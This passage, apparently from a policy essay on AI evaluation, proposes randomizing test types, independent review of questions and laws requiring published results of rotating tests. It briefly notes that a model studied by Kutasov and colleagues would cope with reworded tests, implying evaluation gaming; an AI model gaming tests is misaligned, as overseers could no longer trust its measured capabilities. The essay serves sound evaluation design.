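The random part of the design would have to change more than the wording, since Kutasov and colleagues' model would have coped with new wordings. Evaluators could keep several quite different kinds of test for each aim and draw one or two at random for each model. A second group should check the questions, because secrecy hid many of FrontierMath's errors. Euro NCAP can publish every detail of a test it has retired, but evaluators can't safely do this with questions about making weapons, so outsiders would always see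 less of an AI test than of a crash test.

Tests can change without making developers' legal duties uncertain. A law could require developers to take the current tests and publish the results, without penalizing any particular score. Developers would then know their legal duty years in advance, even if half of the questions changed every six months.
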